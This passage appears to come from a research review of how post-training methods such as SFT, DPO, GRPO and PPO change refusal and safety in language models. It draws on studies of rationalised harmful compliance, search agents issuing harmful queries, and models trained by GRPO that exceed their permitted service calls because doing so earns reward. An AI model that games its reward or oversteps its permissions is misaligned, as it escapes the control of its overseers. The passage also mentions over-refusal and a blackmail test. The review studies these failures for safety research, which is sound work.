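Nemotron is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because it started from a model that had already been distilled into a reasoning model. Yong and Bach compared it with Qwen2.5-Instruct, so the measured loss includes any effect of distillation. UniReason is the only model in the set trained by reinforcement learning alone. The paper identifies its starting model only as "Qwen3", which could mean a pretrained or a chat version. If it was a pretrained version, the comparison would not isolate a loss of trained refusal. For reinforcement learning, the claim that the effect occurs across training methods therefore rests on this one model.

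Both studies tested s1.1-32B, which was trained with SFT, and found that it gave many more harmful answers than the model it started from. Their absolute figures are not comparable because they used different criteria for harm. Yong and Bach counted any answer scoring at least 2 on a five-point scale as a successful attack, and a 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one non-trivial detail. The harm classifier in the Qwen experiments excluded vague or very short answers. Yong and Bach also fixed the reasoning length at 500 tokens, which might not match ordinary use.

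The models could still identify harmful prompts, so forgetting is not an obvious explanation for this loss of refusal. When asked to classify the prompts, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases with a rationalisation, they also described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning.

Yong and Bach tested whether the rationalisations themselves had an effect. They took 102 examples from s1.1-7B and regenerated each rationalising sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed either measure by at most 0.2. Pushing the model's internal state back towards perceiving harm restored refusals. This is good evidence for the mechanism in one SFT model, but they did not test a model trained by reinforcement learning.

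A small amount of safety data prevented most of the loss. Retraining s1.1-7B on its usual 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 safety examples, each containing reasoning about a request followed by a response, gave an ASR of 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the additions. Mathematics and science scores did not fall. The same method reduced the ASR of a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%. Protection was weaker on a set of adversarial prompts, where the ASR of the Qwen model fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. The retrained model still rationalised in about 37% of its safe responses, but then declined.

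Those 50 examples were demonstrations for SFT. The same number of safety prompts might do much less in a GRPO run, because a group of answers gives no training signal when all of them are equally safe. A developer could add a few SFT updates on safety examples to the GRPO run, but the experiment did not test that.

### Search agents that still refuse ordinary requests

Reinforcement learning can also leave refusal unchanged on a standard test while weakening safety elsewhere. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. The reward depended on a correct final answer and the right format. They used both GRPO and PPO, but their main results are for PPO.

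A judge model rated how firmly the tested model refused harmful requests, how safe its whole response was, and how safe each search query was. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. Without any special prompt, refusal scores changed by less than a point after training, staying at about 92 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. This is evidence against the hypothesis that any sustained update without safety data erodes refusal.

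The result changed when a short instruction or a prewritten opening made the model search before it could refuse. Refusal then fell by up to 23.8%, response safety by up to 31.8% and search query safety by up to 69.6%. The original chat models also became less safe, but the decline was larger in the trained models. For example, when asked about money laundering, the original model searched for something harmless and stopped, while the trained model made three searches for different steps of the crime.

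Before training, the model often refused and then searched for a related safe topic, such as the legal consequences of a crime. Rewarding correct answers trains the model to write queries that closely match the question, and it does the same with harmful requests once it skips its refusal. Over 200 training steps, question answering improved while search safety under the trigger fell. GRPO reduced search safety more than PPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but they did not isolate that cause.

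Refusal and search safety also seem to depend on different internal features. In Qwen, the direction most useful for controlling search safety was nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusal. A penalty on movement towards harmful searches restored the original level of safety within 200 steps, using only harmless training questions and without reducing accuracy. A developer who measured only refusal on plain prompts would have missed both the loss of search safety and its recovery.

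### When breaking a rule earns reward

In the arithmetic and search experiments, the training questions were harmless and the reward gave no credit for harmful responses. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* examines a more direct conflict. It used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on simulated work tasks in which the model could get more reward by breaking a stated rule. In one task, the model completed jobs by calling an external service and was allowed only a limited number of calls. Exceeding the limit let it finish more jobs and so get more reward. Every task also had a permitted solution that met the basic goal.

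The table gives results under restricted permission, with 48 attempts per model. "Profitable violations" are those that earned more than any permitted solution could.

| Model | Completed safely | Profitable violations | Amount of work done (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9% | 12.5% | 0.675 |
| Trained on task reward | 25.0% | 70.8% | 0.908 |
| Trained on task reward with a penalty | 91.7% | 0% | 0.689 |

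Because there were so few attempts, the safe-completion rates have margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points, but the differences between them are much larger. Training on task reward alone increased the work the model completed but made it less likely to stay within its permissions. The penalty subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the model broke a rule at any point in the task. It removed the violations that had earned reward, and the model still completed slightly more work than before training.

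A calculation shows how GRPO produces both results. Suppose half the attempts in a group break the rule and receive a reward of 0.9, while the other half comply and receive 0.7. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so violations have an advantage of +1 and compliant attempts have an advantage of −1. With the penalty, violations receive −0.1, the mean becomes 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.4, and the two advantages swap signs. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a reward gap of 0.02 would give advantages of +1 and −1 in a group with no other variation, so GRPO can reinforce violations that receive only slightly more reward than compliant attempts.

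When fewer tasks rewarded violations, the model learned to commit them more slowly, but it still learned. With the same amount of training, the profitable-violation rate on the service task was 18.8% when a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations and 81.3% when all of them did. With longer training, the rate in the one-quarter run reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

This differs from the loss of refusal in Lu and colleagues' arithmetic runs, where the data gave no reward for complying with a malware request. Here, the violations occurred during training and earned reward, so GRPO reinforced them directly. That is also why a penalty for violations worked here, whereas a penalty for harmful compliance would never apply to an answer about common divisors. To protect refusal in an arithmetic run, a developer would need to add harmful prompts or safety examples to training, or limit how much the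 weights change.

The behaviour is also different, because a safe model in these simulations completes the job within its permissions and does not need to refuse it. The results are strong evidence that a badly designed reward can teach unsafe behaviour, and they fit the hypothesis that content matters. They do not help estimate how much refusal disappears when the reward is unrelated to safety. The experiments also used only one 4-billion-parameter model, so the effect of scale is unknown.

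### Why the arithmetic results differ

It is still unclear why GRPO on arithmetic lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's refusal rate by 17 to 18 points, while GRPO on mathematics raised harmful answers in Qwen chat models by only 2 to 4 points.

**The starting checkpoint** is the best-supported explanation. The small model came from an early stage of pretraining and had learned to refuse in a single round of SFT. The Qwen chat models had far more pretraining and their developer's full post-training. The safety branch in Lu and colleagues' experiment shows that the checkpoint matters under GRPO, and their later checkpoints lost less refusal under DPO. The evidence still lacks a GRPO run from one of those later checkpoints.

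**Model size.** The evidence on model size is limited. In the Qwen experiments, harmful answers rose by 2.3 points at 7B and 4.0 at 32B, with overlapping margins of error, so the larger model showed no sign of being more resistant. Yang and colleagues likewise found damage to search safety in models from 3B to 32B. Neither study included a model as small as 1B, where a task-specific update might interfere more with other behaviour. The models in the arithmetic and Qwen studies differed in both size and pretraining, so we cannot separate the two effects.

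The KL penalties in the Qwen runs were probably too weak to explain the small changes. The 32B run had both the larger coefficient and the larger rise in harm, although the difference in model size confounds that comparison. None of these studies varied only the coefficient and measured refusal.

How much the models learned could explain much of the difference. The small models learned arithmetic tasks that they could barely do before training, whereas the Qwen chat models gained at most 0.6 points on MATH500. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, and their chat models already solved more than 90% of GSM8K problems. The chat models' weights may have changed less in ways that affected behaviour.

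One result against this comes from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, where GRPO raised MATH500 accuracy from 64.6% to 78.2% but harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. That model had not been trained to refuse, however, so it may have had less refusal to lose. The search and rule-breaking experiments found more damage as training continued, though neither tracked ordinary refusal. Testing refusal at regular intervals during an arithmetic training run would be a better check.

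**Prompt template.** The Qwen safety tests used a bare prompt without the usual system message and started every answer with "Let's think step by step." This opening can make an immediate refusal less likely. If it had already suppressed some refusals before RLVR, there would have been fewer left for the test to measure. In the search experiments, however, a forced opening revealed damage that did not appear with ordinary prompts.

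Cho and colleagues tried a template without the opening sentence and found that it changed the harmfulness scores of their 32B model. They ran this check only on the model after RLVR, so it does not show whether the template affects the change in harmfulness caused by training.

The two studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues counted refusal phrases, and Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers. If a model stopped refusing 17 of every 100 prompts and a fifth of the new answers were harmful, its rate of harmful answers would rise by 3.4 percentage points, close to the rise in the 32B Qwen model. Any broken answers that the keyword detector counted as lost refusals would widen the gap between the two measures.

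This explanation is plausible, but the search experiments suggest that it may not apply to larger models. In those experiments, refusal and the safety of the whole response both stayed stable on ordinary prompts, and both fell under the trigger. This explanation would be the easiest to check, because the check needs no new training. Researchers could run a harm classifier on the small models' answers after GRPO and a refusal detector on the Qwen answers. If the small models' harmful rate had risen by only a few points, the choice of measure would explain much of the apparent conflict. If it had risen by 15 points or more, the starting checkpoint and the amount of training would be more likely causes.

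## Safety scores by training stage in released models

The Allen Institute for AI publishes safety scores for many of its models after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. In its seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, DPO always lowered the score, and reinforcement learning usually lowered it further. In the newer Olmo 3 reasoning models, the score rose at both stages. Studies by Google DeepMind and OpenAI also found that training after SFT can leave safety roughly unchanged or improve it.

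### Scores after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports an average over six safety tests, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* uses the same evaluation. *Olmo 3* also reports a safety average, but for reasoning models that can write much longer answers, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the other two papers. Higher scores are safer in all three.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Change at DPO | Change at RL |
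|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | PPO | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | PPO | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −5.4 | −0.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B | PPO | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | GRPO | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 | −3.3 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | PPO | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | PPO | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | GRPO | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 | −1.9 | −6.0 |
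| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Modified GRPO | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Modified GRPO | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Modified GRPO, longer run | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | +0.5 | +18.3 |

Across the seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, DPO lowered the safety score by an average of 3.4 points and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Five of the models used PPO for reinforcement learning, and their scores fell by an average of only 0.4 points at that stage. The other two used GRPO and lost about 4 points, compared with 2.6 during DPO. Most of the GRPO loss comes from OLMo 2 32B, so this is weak evidence that GRPO does more damage than DPO, but the table does not support the claim that it does less.

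The drop in safety scores during reinforcement learning also did not track gains in mathematics. OLMo 2 1B gained 9.3 points on GSM8K and lost 2.3 points on safety, while OLMo 2 32B gained 1.9 points on GSM8K and lost 6.0 on safety. DPO raised every model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares chat answers, but the models with the largest gains did not consistently lose the most safety either.

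The tables give no margins of error for safety, so changes of less than a point may be noise. The larger falls are less likely to be noise, and a fall at the DPO stage in all seven older models is unlikely to be chance. But the models share much of their data and method, so they are not seven independent tests.

### Where Tülu 3 lost safety

Lambert and colleagues give refusal rates by type of harm for Tülu 3 8B on two of the six tests, one of which is HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

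| HarmBench category | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 100.0% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Copyright violations | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cybercrime | 96.2% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Harassment and bullying | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| General harm | 94.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Illegal activities | 96.2% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Misinformation | 100.0% | 85.2% | 79.6% |

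These percentages are consistent with a test of 320 prompts, 54 of them about misinformation. On that basis, overall refusal fell from 98.4% to 94.4% after DPO and was 94.7% after RLVR. DPO reduced refusals by a net 13, including 8 on misinformation prompts. RLVR then reduced misinformation refusals by another three but increased refusals in other categories.

On the other test, WildGuardTest, refusal stayed at 95% or above in every category. With the 13 categories weighted equally, average refusal fell by about half a percentage point at each stage.

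HarmBench and WildGuardTest explain little of the fall in the overall safety score. That score is an average of six tests, so its 5.9-point fall represents a total loss of about 35 points. HarmBench and WildGuardTest account for about 5 of those points, which leaves roughly 30 for the other four tests, an average of nearly 8 each. The other tests include Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger, which test resistance to jailbreaks, so much of the loss may have been in jailbreak resistance rather than in refusal of plain requests.

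Lower over-refusal cannot explain the HarmBench losses, because those prompts ask for harmful content, though some of the misinformation requests may be borderline. It could explain part of a fall in an average only if the tests penalised the model for answering harmless prompts. If one of the six tests instead rewarded answering them, lower over-refusal would raise the average and hide part of the safety loss. Given the 5.9-point fall in the six-test average, a 3-point gain on such a test would mean that the other five fell by an average of 7.7 points. DPO did reduce over-refusal in Lu and colleagues' small OLMo 2 model, so larger models may also gain this benefit alongside the safety loss.

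About 15% of the prompts in Tülu 3's DPO pool came from three safety datasets, compared with 12% in its SFT mix, so a lack of safety prompts does not explain the fall. But a safety prompt reinforces refusal only if the preferred answer is a refusal, and the judge in OLMo 2's version of the pipeline did not rate harmlessness.

### Why the Olmo 3 scores rose

Safety prompts made up a smaller share of the DPO data for the Olmo 3 reasoning models, about 6%, but the developers built the preference pairs differently. Qwen 3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. If the larger model handled harmful prompts more safely, these pairs would have taught safer behaviour without needing a judge to prefer it. This could explain why DPO did not lower the safety score, although the developers did not test it.

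The rise during reinforcement learning is more surprising because the training set, roughly 100,000 prompts on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, had no separate safety category. The first 32B release scored 68.8 after 750 training steps. Continuing the run to 2,300 steps produced Olmo 3.1, which scored 83.6. This is evidence against the hypothesis that any sustained update without safety data erodes safety.

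It is less clear what improved. Some rewards for general chat came from a language-model judge, which may have scored safe answers higher. The model also became better at following precise instructions during the longer run, gaining about 20 points on the IFBench test, and this might have helped it complete its answers in the form the safety tests required. The safety average does not separate these possibilities from an increase in refusal.

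Starting scores also matter, because the OLMo 2 models scored about 94 after SFT and had little room to improve, while the Olmo 3 models scored about 65 and had much more. Latif and colleagues found that the 7B model gave more unsafe answers after DPO, which shows that the direction of a small change can depend on the test.

OLMo 2 32B lost 6 points during GRPO despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, whereas the Olmo 3 models improved without one. The penalty therefore does not explain the contrast between the two generations, and even a fairly strong penalty is not always enough to preserve safety. This comparison does not show that removing the penalty helps, because the developers also changed several other parts of GRPO and used different data.

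### One row with three explanations

OLMo 2 7B's safety score fell from 94.6 after SFT to 93.7 after DPO and 93.3 after PPO. The simplest explanation for these drops of 0.9 and 0.4 points is that DPO reduces safety about twice as much as PPO.

The order of the stages could produce the same figures even if the two algorithms were equally damaging. Suppose 1.62 points of the original score depended on fragile safety behaviour, and each algorithm removes five-ninths of whatever fragile behaviour remains. The first stage would remove 0.9 points, leaving 0.72, and the second would remove 0.4. If the developers had swapped the stages, reinforcement learning would have caused the larger fall.

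A third possible explanation involves the amount of training. The DPO dataset had 366,700 prompts with two answers each, or about 733,000 answers, while reinforcement learning used at most 100,000 sampled answers. Per 100,000 answers, DPO therefore lowered the safety score by at most 0.12 points and reinforcement learning by at least 0.4, more than three times as much.

None of these explanations is clearly right. An answer in DPO does not represent the same amount of learning as an answer in PPO, and both falls are small enough to be partly noise. The same problem affects rows with a GRPO stage, because every model in the table went through DPO first. A practical reason for this order is that the Olmo 3 developers found reinforcement learning improved performance more after DPO than directly after SFT.

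The published safety scores may also reflect how developers chose checkpoints. When OLMo 2's developers compared learning rates for DPO, they plotted an average that left out safety. They then applied RLVR to the best-performing 7B and 13B DPO checkpoints. The 13B model had two extra rounds of reinforcement learning because its mathematics scores were lower than those of an earlier version. Choosing checkpoints mainly for capability could make the published safety losses larger than those of a typical run. Olmo 3's developers chose checkpoints using their full evaluation suite and informal tests, which could favour safer models. A different training run with the same algorithms might therefore have had a different safety score.

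### Gemini after SFT and in production

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a different way to trace behaviour to a training stage. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT data mixture and compared them with the production models. Any large difference would come from what the production models went through after SFT, including reinforcement learning.

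They compared the models on four kinds of evidence:

- Safety: how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and how often it refused harmless prompts that looked harmful.
- Alignment: how often it made the wrong choice in a written dilemma, and whether it seemed aware that it was being tested.
- Reward hacking: how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program measured by a timing script.
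- Ordinary use: how often several behaviours appeared in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across these evaluations, including on safety, which covered both unsafe answers and over-refusal. The finding surprised the researchers, who caution that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

The comparison measures the net effect of all training after SFT. It is good evidence that a full production pipeline can leave a model about as safe as it was after SFT, but it does not show that reinforcement learning has no effect on safety. Training on mathematics could have weakened refusal, and later safety training could have restored it. The comparison also does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other stages, such as preference training.

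It also leaves open where the SFT behaviour came from. Google DeepMind's follow-up post *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three unusual traits in the SFT-only models: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing training responses that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly, so a behaviour can appear during SFT without coming from a small set of obvious examples. If earlier models wrote some of the training responses, SFT could also pass on behaviour those models learned from reinforcement learning.

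### Reinforcement learning that rewards safer behaviour

An OpenAI experiment gives more direct evidence about the content of the reward. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. They trained the baseline on only a standard mixture of reinforcement-learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that mixture with realistic conversations designed to test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They rewarded answers in these conversations according to written criteria for each one.

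The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of its training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The evaluations covered safety, deception, reward hacking and health, so most of them did not measure refusal.

The improvement depended on the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved on seven. This supports the content hypothesis, because the reward changed while the prompts and amount of training stayed the same. Rewarding helpfulness did not significantly lower the scores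 either, but that reward applied to only 5% of the data.

The trait-trained model also refused more often, declining 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%, so the training may have caused a little more over-refusal. More refusal does not explain all of the improvement, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers considered only questions that both models answered.

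These refusal rates come from two models after reinforcement learning. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase refusal relative to an otherwise similar run when the reward favours safer behaviour. They do not show whether the standard mixture had lowered refusal from its starting level, so the trait data could have prevented a loss, added new refusals, or done both.

The researchers also tested whether the improvements lasted. They fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, then measured how far the models' scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

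| Evaluation | Fall in model without reinforcement learning | Fall in trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other behaviour. However, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so some or all of the protection might have come from the standard mixture rather than the trait data. If so, reinforcement learning could make safe behaviour more durable even without a reward for these traits.

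One test compared the trait-trained model with the better-matched baseline by prompting both to give bad medical advice. The baseline's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell less than half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. Because the two models differed only in 5% of their reinforcement-learning data, the trait training is the likely cause of the greater resistance. The test did not involve further training, so it does not show whether the trait-trained model would also keep more of its refusal through a later round of DPO or GRPO.
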